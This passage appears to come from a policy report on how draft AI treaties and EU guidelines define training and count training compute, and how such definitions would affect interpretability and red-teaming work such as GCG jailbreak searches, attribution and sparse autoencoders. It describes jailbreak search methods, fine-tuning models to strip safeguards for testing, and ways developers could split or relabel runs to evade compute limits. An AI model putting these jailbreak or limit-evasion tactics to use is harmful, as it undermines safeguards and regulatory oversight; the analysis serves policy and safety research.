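| Gradient-searched prompt | The words of a prompt | Training | Not training |
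| Training-data attribution | Nothing | Training | Not training |
| Learned prompt | Numbers fed to a frozen model | Training | Depends on the meaning of "parameters" |
| Adapter | New weights attached to a frozen model | Training | Training, if new weights count |

A saliency map is the easiest case, because the researcher only reads the gradients for the input and changes nothing. The software may also compute gradients for the weights if nobody switched that off, but it doesn't update the weights, so the setting makes no legal difference.

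Using gradients to search for a prompt, such as a GCG string, is optimization, but it optimizes the prompt's tokens rather than the model's parameters. Anyone could type the finished string into the same model. The MIRI draft's mention of prompting supports this reading, although it appears in the definition of frontier methods, not that of a training run. Under the state laws, it would be hard to call a string of text a material modification of the model.

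Training-data attribution most closely resembles training in its computation, because it computes weight gradients. But as long as nobody applies those gradients to the weights, it is not a training run under the MIRI definition and does not contribute to an update under the Commission's.

This result can change if a developer uses the scores to choose documents for the next model. The MIRI list of frontier methods includes data curation, so research on better ways of choosing data could be restricted even though the attribution itself isn't training. The exclusion for methods that don't change a trained model's parameters probably doesn't cover this research, because choosing data, designing a network and designing a tokenizer never change a trained model by themselves, and all of them are on the list. The exclusion makes more sense as a limit on what counts after a model has been trained.

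### What counts as a parameter

For learned prompts and adapters, the answer depends on what the model is and which numbers belong to it.

An adapter should be the easier of the two. Suppose a developer freezes w1 at 3 in the two-weight model and attaches a new weight a, which starts at zero, so that h = (w1 + a) · x. The gradient for a is 2, the same as for w1. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves a to −0.02, and the layer now multiplies its input by 2.98. Updating w1 directly gave the same layer in the first section. The developer can also add a to w1 afterwards and delete the adapter, which leaves an ordinary model with a changed weight.

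A rule would have little reason to treat these two routes differently, but careless wording could have that effect. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting "the model weights of a trained model", and a developer could argue that adding an adapter leaves those weights unchanged. The MIRI definition of a training run is safer because it refers to an AI's parameters, and the AI in use includes the adapter. MIRI's definition of frontier methods refers to changing "the parameters of a trained model", so it is open to the same objection as SB 1047's. A drafter could close the gap by writing "changes or adds parameters".

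Learned prompts are harder. In the MIRI draft, parameters are "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", with weights and biases as examples. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. The previous section's example had a tuned constant c, which the developer adds to every input of the two-weight model. Multiplying out the first layer gives

h = w1 · (x + c) = w1 · x + w1 · c

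The last term is a bias. If the developer tunes c to −0.3, the model gives the same output for every input as it would if its first layer had a bias of −0.9. If the developer had tuned that bias directly, it would be a parameter under the draft's examples, but the draft doesn't clearly cover tuning c.

Learned prompts usually sit in front of the user's tokens rather than being added to their embeddings, so they don't reduce to a bias this neatly, but the legal difficulty is the same.

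A learned prompt could reasonably count as prompting, which the draft leaves out of frontier methods, because it enters the network where ordinary text does. But it is also a saved set of numbers, which the developer finds by the same procedure as an adapter. The phrase about propagation doesn't settle the question. It could cover only numbers stored inside the network, or almost anything that affects how information moves through it, including the layout of the layers and perhaps an ordinary prompt, since attention depends on the tokens.

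The wording of the other texts also leaves it unclear whether a learned prompt counts. The Commission counts updates to parameters "in the model", and California defines model weights as parameters "in a frontier model". A learned prompt is in the product that customers use, but whether it is in the model depends on what counts as part of the model. Under the state laws, it could also be one of the "other material modifications", although the two examples before that phrase, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, normally change weights.

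Whether a learned prompt counts as a parameter can make a large difference to the training compute. Suppose a developer tunes a learned prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens. The forward passes and activation gradients take 4 FLOP per model parameter for each token, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the prompt is a parameter, all of that computation contributes to parameter updates and counts as training compute. Otherwise the training compute is zero. Tuning an adapter on the same data would take only slightly more computation, and all of it would count.

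A drafter could avoid the question of location by asking whether the result lasts. Such a rule might cover any numbers that an automated process tunes and the developer then applies to later inputs. This would include adapters, learned prompts and the constant c, but still exclude saliency maps and attribution scores. It might also include RPO, the defence from the red-teaming studies that adds a gradient-tuned text to every prompt, even though that text consists of ordinary tokens and a person could have written something like it by hand. Excluding anything a user could type would solve this, but the rule would then treat a tuned text and a tuned list of numbers differently when they do the same job.

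The better wording depends largely on how much a learned prompt can change a model's behavior. If the effect is small, governments could leave learned prompts out of the definition and keep the simpler rule. Either way, they should state in the text whether learning a prompt counts as training, because the general definition leaves this unclear.

### A search inside a training run

Adversarial training combines work that an update test leaves out with work that it counts. The developer wants weights that do well even on the worst small change to each input:

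minimize over the weights: the average of [ the maximum of L(w, x + δ) over all δ within the limit ε ]

Here L is the loss, w the weights, x a training example and δ the change to x. The software approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent, then takes one training step on the result.

In the two-weight model, let x be 2, the target 1 and the limit 0.5. The gradient for x is 3, so the search raises x as far as the limit allows, to 2.5. The output is now 3.75 and the loss about 3.8. The weight gradients are about 3.4 for w1 and 20.6 for w2, compared with 2 and 12 at the original input. The search doesn't change the weights, but it determines how far the next step moves them.

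The search can make up most of the computation in this loop. If a forward pass takes F operations, each search step takes about 2F, for the forward pass and the activation gradients, and the training step takes about 3F. With ten search steps, each update takes about 23F, compared with about 3F in ordinary training, and the search accounts for about 87 per cent of the total.

Under the MIRI definition, the whole loop should count, because it is one process that optimizes parameters. The state laws lead to the same result if the search is part of the "original training run". The Commission's first definition again depends on the word "directly". A developer could argue that only the 3F contributes directly to the update and that the search merely prepares an example. But every update uses the result of the search, and the weight gradients would be different without it.

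Counting search steps as training could give a company legal duties it would not otherwise have. A run whose training steps take 2 × 10²² FLOP is well below the Commission's threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. With ten search steps per update, the full loop takes about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in estimates of training compute, far less than this difference.

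A developer might also try to split the loop by running the searches as a separate job and declaring them as red-teaming. This is easy to do with a fixed collection of attacks, and often innocent. A red team may collect jailbreaks for its own report, and months later a colleague may decide to train the next version of the model to resist them. Under the Commission's cumulative measure, compute used to generate private training data counts, even if the developer throws the data away, while compute used for purely diagnostic red-teaming does not. The search was not training when it ran, but its compute could start to count long after it finished.

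Full adversarial training is harder to disguise this way, because each search has to attack the current weights. After every update, the developer would have to send new weights to the supposedly separate red-teaming job, so the weights would be frozen during each search but would change between searches. An update test can cover this case if its drafters require the weights to stay the same for an entire declared project, not just during each search.

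## The case for exemptions by purpose and by size

Drafters could also define training broadly and then list exemptions based on a computation's purpose, its size, or both. The definition could be as crude as the gradient-occurrence test if the exemptions protected most harmless work.

The main argument for this approach is that a broad definition covers new training methods from the start, and the developer has to show that an exemption applies. A narrow definition may miss a new method until governments amend the text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting compute by default in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service. They doubt that any regulator can predict how training will change, and they warn that each definition gives developers a reason to design methods that technically comply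 but defeat its purpose.

### What the Commission's guidelines spare

The EU already has a list of this kind. It is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the same guidelines whose two definitions of training compute the previous section compared. Under paragraph 119, developers using the cumulative measure should generally count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Paragraph 122 then gives examples of compute they need not count. Two of them cover most research on frozen models:

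- compute for "purely diagnostic processes" that don't enhance the model's capabilities, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- compute that enhances capabilities only through lessons people learn, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training

A red team's jailbreak search fits the first exemption. Interpretability isn't on the list, but one of the two exemptions would normally cover it. If researchers use attribution patching to find out why a model makes arithmetic mistakes, and then design a better training method, the work is no longer purely diagnostic. It helped make a model more capable, though it did so through what the researchers learned.

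Paragraph 122 also exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The imitation tool in *Circuit Tracing* would probably be exempt too, even though building it counts as training under an update test.

Without the first exemption, the law would discourage the testing it requires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing. If the compute used for this testing counted as training compute, more thorough testing could push a model just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold over it.

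The second exemption assumes that a person learns from the results. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed new attack methods. An agent could also use the results of gradient experiments to adjust a training recipe. It is unclear whether the exemption would apply if no human had learned anything. The Commission expects to revise the list as technology evolves, and this gap seems worth addressing when it does.

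In the EU, these exemptions only affect how much compute is counted toward a total, but under a treaty that prohibits training, the same wording would determine whether researchers were allowed to run an experiment.

### Authorizing exemptions one at a time

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no standing exemption for safety work. Under Article IV(4), the technical body that administers the agreement may authorize "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a supervised training run above the draft's upper limit, or give a smaller run a presumption of approval. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a carve-out, and at first the only members are the United States and China.

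The draft's definition of a training run requires a process that optimizes parameters, so research on frozen weights needs no exemption. Article IV(4) matters for evaluations that do change weights, such as fine-tuning a model to see what it could do without its safeguards. If the drafters instead defined training by whether gradients are computed, large attribution studies and jailbreak searches would also depend on Article IV(4).

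A standing exemption is faster because researchers can start work as soon as they decide it applies. Without a carve-out, a training run in the draft's monitored range needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The run may also use only techniques on an approved list, which would delay any new method. A carve-out for a whole class of work would shorten later waits, but somebody would still have to obtain that carve-out first.

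How quickly officials grant a carve-out also depends on what happens when a government is undecided. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a carve-out stands unless a council member vetoes it. The website version, *Article IV*, requires two-thirds of the council to vote in favour, so a government could block a carve-out by failing to vote.

Both approaches leave someone with discretion. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer decides what is "purely diagnostic", and officials may disagree later. This is now a practical risk for companies, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Under Article IV(4), officials decide before the work starts. The article gives no criteria for what is safe,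 so either of the two founding governments could hold up the other's safety research to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

The likely abuses also differ. Under a standing exemption, a developer can label ordinary development as evaluation, and an inspector may never learn that the job took place. Officials can misuse their power to authorize jobs, but an application at least creates a record that inspectors can compare with the job. A treaty could combine the two approaches, with a standing exemption for small jobs and authorization for large ones.

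### Limits by size

Officials can apply a size limit without knowing why somebody ran a computation. Scher and colleagues set three limits on the FLOP in a training run. The last column shows how long 16 NVIDIA H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would take to reach each limit running at half their peak speed in 8-bit precision.

| Limit | What it does | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
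| 10²³ FLOP | Prohibits larger post-training runs | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibits larger training runs of any kind | 2 years |

Post-training means further training of a model after its initial training. The draft also counts all new training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. The lower limit is meant to prevent large modifications to those models, many of which already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

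A separate rule requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. An undeclared cluster just small enough to comply could pass the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, where runs are prohibited. The hardware rule therefore makes the upper limit much harder to break in secret than the lower one.

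A size limit mainly helps people who would never apply for an exemption. The student who calls `loss.backward()` on a laptop and the researcher whose purpose is unclear or mixed could both carry on without filing anything, even under a gradient-occurrence test. A 500-step GCG run on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so nearly 28,000 such runs would fit under the limit of 10²² FLOP.

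Large safety projects, such as tracing a model's outputs back to its whole training corpus, would still need an exemption by purpose. The hardware rule would affect some safety researchers regardless of what they do. A group with three standard servers of eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit, even if it never changed a weight. The carve-outs in Article IV(4) apply to the limits on training, not to the hardware rule, so the group might have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

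The limits could also change during a project. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP limit immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties under EU rules only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the draft agreement's limit for post-training. A relative limit like this works well for sparing small companies paperwork, but in a treaty meant to stop models from becoming more capable, it would give the largest allowance to people modifying the models that took the most compute to train.

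### Splitting jobs and adding them up

A FLOP limit also needs a rule for what counts as one run. A developer who wants to use 5 × 10²² FLOP could stay below the monitoring limit by dividing the work into six runs of about 8 × 10²¹, each starting from the previous run's saved weights. The draft agreement's definition of a training run doesn't specify where one run ends and the next begins.

The draft addresses the splitting of hardware more directly. Owners may not break up a cluster to escape the rule, link small clusters together, or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The draft also restricts research on distributed training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

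For ordinary training, regulators could solve the problem by adding up the compute used for each model. Each of the six runs needs the weights from the one before, so all six contribute to the finished model. Their compute adds up to 5 × 10²² FLOP however the developer divides it.

Frozen-weight jobs don't form such a chain. Ten thousand jailbreak searches on the same model can run in any order, in different buildings, and none needs the results of another. A gradient-occurrence test with a size limit would therefore need some other way of adding them up, and each has a drawback:

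- Counting each job separately would leave almost everything below the limit. A cluster of 16 H100s could run small gradient experiments all year, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, without any of them needing approval.
- Adding up all the work on one model would combine experiments by people who have never met. With a popular open model, nobody would know when the total reached the limit.
- Adding up a facility's work over a year would give one operator a total to track, but a large laboratory would reach the limit much sooner than a small one doing the same kind of research.

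An annual total for each facility seems the most practical of these, but governments would also have to stop operators from opening new facilities just to get more allowances.

Erben and colleagues propose a shared allowance to address a related problem, the burden of tracking every minor technique in a training run. Developers would not have to track techniques in detail if those techniques together used less than 20 per cent of the training compute, unless officials asked about a particular one. A developer would gain nothing by splitting one technique into ten, because all ten would count towards the same 20 per cent.

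### When a test result becomes training data

The main weakness of an exemption by purpose is that the purpose can change after the computation has finished. In the previous section's example, a red team finds jailbreaks and a colleague later uses them for training. Suppose the team ran 10,000 GCG searches of 500 steps each on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The colleague then trains the model to refuse the 1,000 most effective strings.

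The Commission's guidelines probably count the searches from that point on, even if learning to refuse is not a capability, because paragraph 120 applies to private synthetic data in general, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, all 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would count here, not just a tenth.

Small changes in the developer's process could alter this result. Paragraph 122 exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could lower its total by publishing the jailbreaks before training on them, though that would be a poor reason to publish working attacks. The developer could also have a researcher read the report and write new training examples by hand. The model might learn much the same thing, but the searches would have contributed only through what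 the researcher learned.

Paragraph 120 also mentions only the forward passes used to generate the data. This hardly matters for GCG, where backward passes are about 0.2 per cent of the computation, but they are about half of it for a collection of adversarial images. The general rule in paragraph 119 would presumably include those backward passes, because the images would have been harder to find without them.

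Erben and colleagues would decide which computation to count by how closely the data depend on the model. They count computation that creates "model-specific inputs that depend on the current model state", and recommend leaving out computation used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. Under this test, the computation used to create a jailbreak would count if the jailbreak works only on the model under attack, but could be left out if it also works on other models, which makes it more dangerous.

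In the EU, the searches in this example would rarely affect a company's duties, since they amount to less than 0.04 per cent of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. They would matter more under the draft agreement's limit of 10²² FLOP if its drafters adopted a similar counting rule. Refusal training that took 8 × 10²¹ FLOP would need no approval by itself. With the searches included, the total would be 1.16 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer would need approval to repair a weakness that its red team had found.

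A treaty could avoid this by never counting exempt work, whatever happens to the results. But then a developer could give a model a million mathematics problems, call the exercise an evaluation, keep the correct solutions and train on them. Reinforcement learning collects attempts in much the same way. Prohibiting all reuse of results from exempt work would prevent this, but it would also stop developers from training models to resist the attacks testers find, which is one of the main reasons for testing.

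A provisional exemption seems better than either. The developer would record the FLOP of each exempt job and add them to a model's total only if the job's results entered that model's training data. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft agreement already gives officials supervised access to the training data and code, so they could search the data for stored red-team results. They would easily find exact copies but could miss attacks that another model had reworded. Developers don't have to report smaller runs, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records for those.

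### A precedent from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits both the purpose and the quantity of the chemicals it restricts most tightly, known as Schedule 1, which include nerve agents such as sarin. Governments need small amounts of these chemicals to test protective equipment, and some have uses in research or medicine. Sarin for testing a gas mask is chemically the same as sarin for an attack, just as a red team's gradient is the same as an attacker's. Chemical analysis can't establish the purpose, so the treaty also limits the amount.

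According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, states may transfer these chemicals to one another only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The amounts must be justified by the purpose, and the total may not exceed one tonne. The treaty's rules on production have several levels:

- Laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declarations or inspections.
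- Other facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year for these purposes with their government's approval.
- One further approved facility in each state may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Larger amounts require a single small-scale facility, which each state has to declare.

The smallest allowance doesn't cover protective work, presumably because that work is closest to military use. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small attribution studies but require declarations for jailbreak searches, which produce something an attacker could use.

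The treaty's annual limits for each facility also provide a model for adding up frozen-weight jobs. A laboratory can't avoid the 100-gram limit by making ten 50-gram batches, because the limit applies to the year's total. Governments could similarly allow a small annual amount of gradient work without paperwork, require declarations above that amount, and set a national maximum.

States still use the chemical allowance. The OPCW (2025), which administers the treaty, lists 24 states that have declared Schedule 1 facilities, and 21 of them submitted their plans for 2026. An AI treaty would have to deal with far more sites because any laptop can compute gradients, so its lowest level would need to cover nearly all of them.

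The treaty's timetable would be too slow for red teams that have to test a model before its release. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' website requires states to declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, and to give the same notice of changes to what they declared. Advance declaration could work for a facility and its annual allowance, but not for individual experiments.

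Amounts of computation are also harder to check than amounts of a chemical. An inspector can weigh a stock of sarin and compare it with the records, but a finished computation leaves nothing to weigh. Its results can also be copied and reused, whereas a laboratory can use each gram of sarin only once.

Finally, the same amount of computation doesn't always carry the same risk. Frozen-weight research can use a great deal of computation without making a model more capable, while averaging two models produces a new one with very little. The risk also changes as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve in three years what now takes 2.7 × 10²³. The draft agreement restricts research into better training methods partly for this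 reason, but governments would probably still have to lower the limits from time to time. Each reduction would also leave less computation for safety research, unless a separate exemption protected it.

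## How much safety research a gradient test would catch

A gradient-occurrence test without a size limit would catch more than half of the main methods in interpretability and red-teaming. But most of the computation it would catch goes to training research tools, which an update test would also catch. Although many methods use gradients on frozen weights, most of them need little computation.

### Sorting the methods

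Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify interpretability methods by the part of the network they examine, the task they serve and whether the researcher intervenes in the model. These categories don't show which methods need a backward pass. Reading activations and inspecting gradients both count as observation in their scheme, but a test based on whether gradients are computed would treat only the second as training.

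The table sorts 20 common methods by what they normally require.

| | Forward passes only | Backward pass, frozen weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Logit lens; activation patching; steering; reading features with a finished sparse autoencoder | Saliency maps; attribution patching; attribution graphs; feature visualization; training-data attribution | Probes; tuned lenses; sparse autoencoders |
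| Red-teaming | Human testers; templates; rewriting by a second model; evolutionary search | GCG; projected gradient descent on images | Attacker models; fine-tuning the model under test |

A gradient-occurrence test would catch 8 of the 12 interpretability methods and 4 of the 8 red-teaming methods, or 12 of the 20 in total. An update test would catch only the five that train something. These numbers are rough because each method counts equally, however widely it is used, and someone else might split or merge the entries differently.

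The logit lens multiplies a layer's activations by the table of weights the model uses to produce its final output, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A tuned lens first applies a small correction, which the researcher has to train. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

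Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a forward pass, or subtracts it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a model that mixed Chinese text into its reply to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the SAE's features by how active they were, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it, and the reply stayed in English. These steps took only forward passes, but training the SAE beforehand required computing gradients. Some of the work a gradient-occurrence test permits therefore depends on work the test would catch.

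Whether a strict gradient-occurrence test catches a probe can depend on the algorithm used to train it. Software usually trains probes with gradients, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also mention probes based on ridge regression, for which an exact formula gives the best weights. A researcher who used the formula would not need a backward pass, so the test would miss that probe even if it did the same job as one trained with gradients.

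A gradient test would catch a larger share of projects than of methods, because most projects combine several methods. Li and Subramani found their neuron circuits with gradients, then tested them by setting components to zero, which takes only forward passes. The testing would be lawful under a strict rule, but without the gradient step they would have had no neuron circuits to test.

### What testers use before a release

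Outside testers can seldom compute gradients. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they often have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They can't see activations, gradients or weights.

The tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 fit this description. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, records the deepest access that any outside evaluator had. Evaluators could query the model with its safety filters off, a "helpful-only" or base version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and early versions of the model. All this access went through an inference interface, so the evaluators could use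 any of the forward-only red-teaming methods in the table, but not GCG.

Developers have the weights and can use any method, but much of their testing for dangerous capabilities also consists of running the model. The institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers try to bring out everything a model can do. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a task as solved if one of five attempts succeeds, neither of which needs a backward pass.

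Even in research on attacks, gradients have a smaller role than readers might infer from the table. Nasr and colleagues used gradients through the target model against only one of the 12 defences they attacked. A gradient-occurrence test would therefore disrupt interpretability research much more than it would disrupt current pre-release testing.

### Most experiments are far below 10²² FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires no approval or monitoring for training runs below 10²² FLOP. If governments combined this limit with a gradient-occurrence test, they would exempt nearly all frozen-weight research. The table compares the limit with the estimated FLOP for single computations, two whole studies and one large set of tools.

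| Work | FLOP | How many fit under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on one prompt, 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 24 million |
| All gradient scores in the study by Li and Subramani | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 40,000 |
| One GCG run, 7-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 28,000 |
| One SAE with 131,000 features, 9-billion-parameter model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 220 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 search methods | up to 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 13 |
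| Tracing outputs to 160 billion tokens, 8-billion-parameter model | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs | over 6 × 10²² | none |

With 6,000 examples per model, all the gradient scores for the five models that Li and Subramani studied took less computation than one GCG run. This estimate assumes 100 tokens per example and five points for integrated gradients. The models have about 14 billion parameters in total.

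Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison was a large study by academic standards, with up to 2,520 attempts, but it would use less than a tenth of the allowance.

Red-teaming a large model with long prompts can come much closer to the limit. On a model with 100 billion parameters and prompts of 1,000 tokens, a 500-step GCG run takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A red team that ran one search for each of 200 harmful requests would use about 1.03 × 10²² FLOP, just over the limit if officials treated the searches as one job. The backward passes in all 200 searches would account for only 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of that. Efficient software would reuse stored results for the text before the added string, which could greatly reduce the total.

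### Tracing outputs through a whole corpus

Training-data attribution is the main exception among frozen-weight methods. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For each passage they computed the gradients for all of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights except the token embeddings. This takes a forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients, so the usual 6PD estimate for training applies:

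6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (160 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The attribution search would just fit under the limit. Training the model took two passes through the same text, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the search used about half as much computation. A second search, perhaps to try another version of the method, would bring the total to about as much as training took.

TrackStar reduces computation by calculating these gradients only once and saving a compressed version for each passage, a list of 65,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, the full index takes up about 96 terabytes. To investigate another output, the researcher computes the gradient for that output and compares it with the index. Some other methods compress gradients more accurately by fitting the compression to the question, but Chang and colleagues point out that these methods have to recompute the gradients for the whole corpus whenever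 the question changes. On this corpus, that would take another 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for each new batch of questions.

The same work on a model closer to the frontier would go far beyond the limit. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Searching all of its training data could take a similar amount. A gradient-occurrence test would count that search as training, and it would exceed even the 10²⁴ FLOP limit above which the draft prohibits training without a carve-out.

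Researchers could stay under 10²² FLOP by searching only part of the data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit allows a search of about 24 billion tokens, or 1.7 per cent of the 1.4 trillion that Google DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Researchers studying large models have often searched only part of the data because a complete search took too much compute. If a model behaves badly because of a few unusual documents, a random sample will probably miss them.

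Choosing the sample by keyword would help with some questions. But many of the texts that TrackStar ranked highly for a fact didn't state it. They contained similar names, or described the same kind of relation between other people and places, and seemed to make the model more likely to give the answer. A keyword search would probably miss many of these texts.

### Training the tools

Sparse autoencoders use far more computation than most frozen-weight experiments. If x is the list of activations at some point in a language model, an SAE computes

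features = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ · features + b₂

where σ sets most of the features to zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, the constants b₁ and b₂, and sometimes the cut-off below which a feature becomes zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, often with a penalty for each active feature. With few features allowed at once, the SAE has to find directions that are useful on their own.

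In sparse autoencoder (SAE) training, the language model normally supplies only the activations. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training SAEs on a frozen model in an "inference-only" setting. The backward pass runs only through the SAE. Both tests would still count this as training, because the SAE's weights change.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting variants that differ in how many features may be active. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, because storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again.

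The project used over 20 per cent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6PD rule. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same amount of compute as 175,000 GCG runs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

No SAE in the release comes near the limit of 10²² FLOP. An SAE with 131,000 features for the 9-billion-parameter model has about 0.94 billion parameters, and training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips would need about a day to train it. The largest SAEs have about a million features and take roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. Officials would never have to approve an SAE if they counted each one as a separate run, but the whole release would be more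 than six times over the limit if they counted it as one project.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The company reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. If each tool was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, as in the first release, the 6PD rule gives 2.4 × 10²² to 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. The true figure could be lower, because the software skips much of the arithmetic for inactive features in tools that span several layers.

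The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describes two practices that would complicate the counting:

- Some tools start from others. The team built multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, and adapted SAEs for the base models to the chat versions. A rule that adds up all the computation behind a set of weights would charge the later tools for the earlier ones as well.
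- For a few tools, the backward pass does go through the language model. The software replaces some activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measures how much the model's predictions change, and works back through the frozen layers above to the SAE. Only the SAE's weights change. The purpose is to find features that matter for the model's predictions as well as for copying its activations.

*Qwen-Scope*, a similar collection from another developer, provides two SAEs for every layer of seven models. The 544 SAEs have about 250 billion parameters in total. Training each on 4 to 16 billion tokens would take between 6 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in total, so the collection could fall on either side of the limit.

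The Qwen team also used its SAEs to improve models. To reduce unwanted switches between languages, it added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises features for the wrong language. To produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, it steered a model into repeating itself, which the model rarely did on its own. A count of safety research that includes every SAE will therefore include some ordinary product development.

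Smaller groups can build useful tools while staying far below the limit. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes training 36 SAEs for each of several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 150 million tokens and one to six GPUs. Even if every SAE needed its own pass through the language model, a set of 36 would take under 10²⁰ FLOP. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on a single NVIDIA A100. Even at the chip's full advertised speed, which no real job reaches, that would be 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

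### Attacker models and fine-tuned copies

Red teams also do some training, though usually on a smaller scale. Nasr and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes the attack prompts. The target model runs only forward passes, so the attack works through an ordinary inference interface. Both tests would catch the attacker's training.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter attacker model is trained over 10,000 attempts against a 70-billion-parameter target, with 200-token attacks and 300-token replies. Writing the attacks and learning from them takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the target's forward passes take about 7 × 10¹⁷. The total is a little more than two GCG runs on a 7-billion-parameter model would take, and most of it is inference on the target, which isn't being trained.

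Fine-tuning the model under test to see what it could do without its safeguards is different, because it produces a changed version of a powerful model. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so more than 160 such tests would together use less than 10²² FLOP. Without a size limit, an update test would catch them all, and evaluators would need an exemption whichever test the drafters chose.

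### What evaluators would lose

A gradient-occurrence test would take away little of the access outside evaluators have now, but it could keep them from getting the access many researchers think they need. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. If a tester's prompts fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts were poor.

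Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, develop this argument for tests of dangerous capabilities. They expect deeper access to reduce the number of dangers that testers miss, and to give governments and the public more reason to trust the results. They distinguish three levels:

| Level of access | What evaluators can use | What a gradient-occurrence test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs | Nothing |
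| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens | Nothing, if evaluators only read them |
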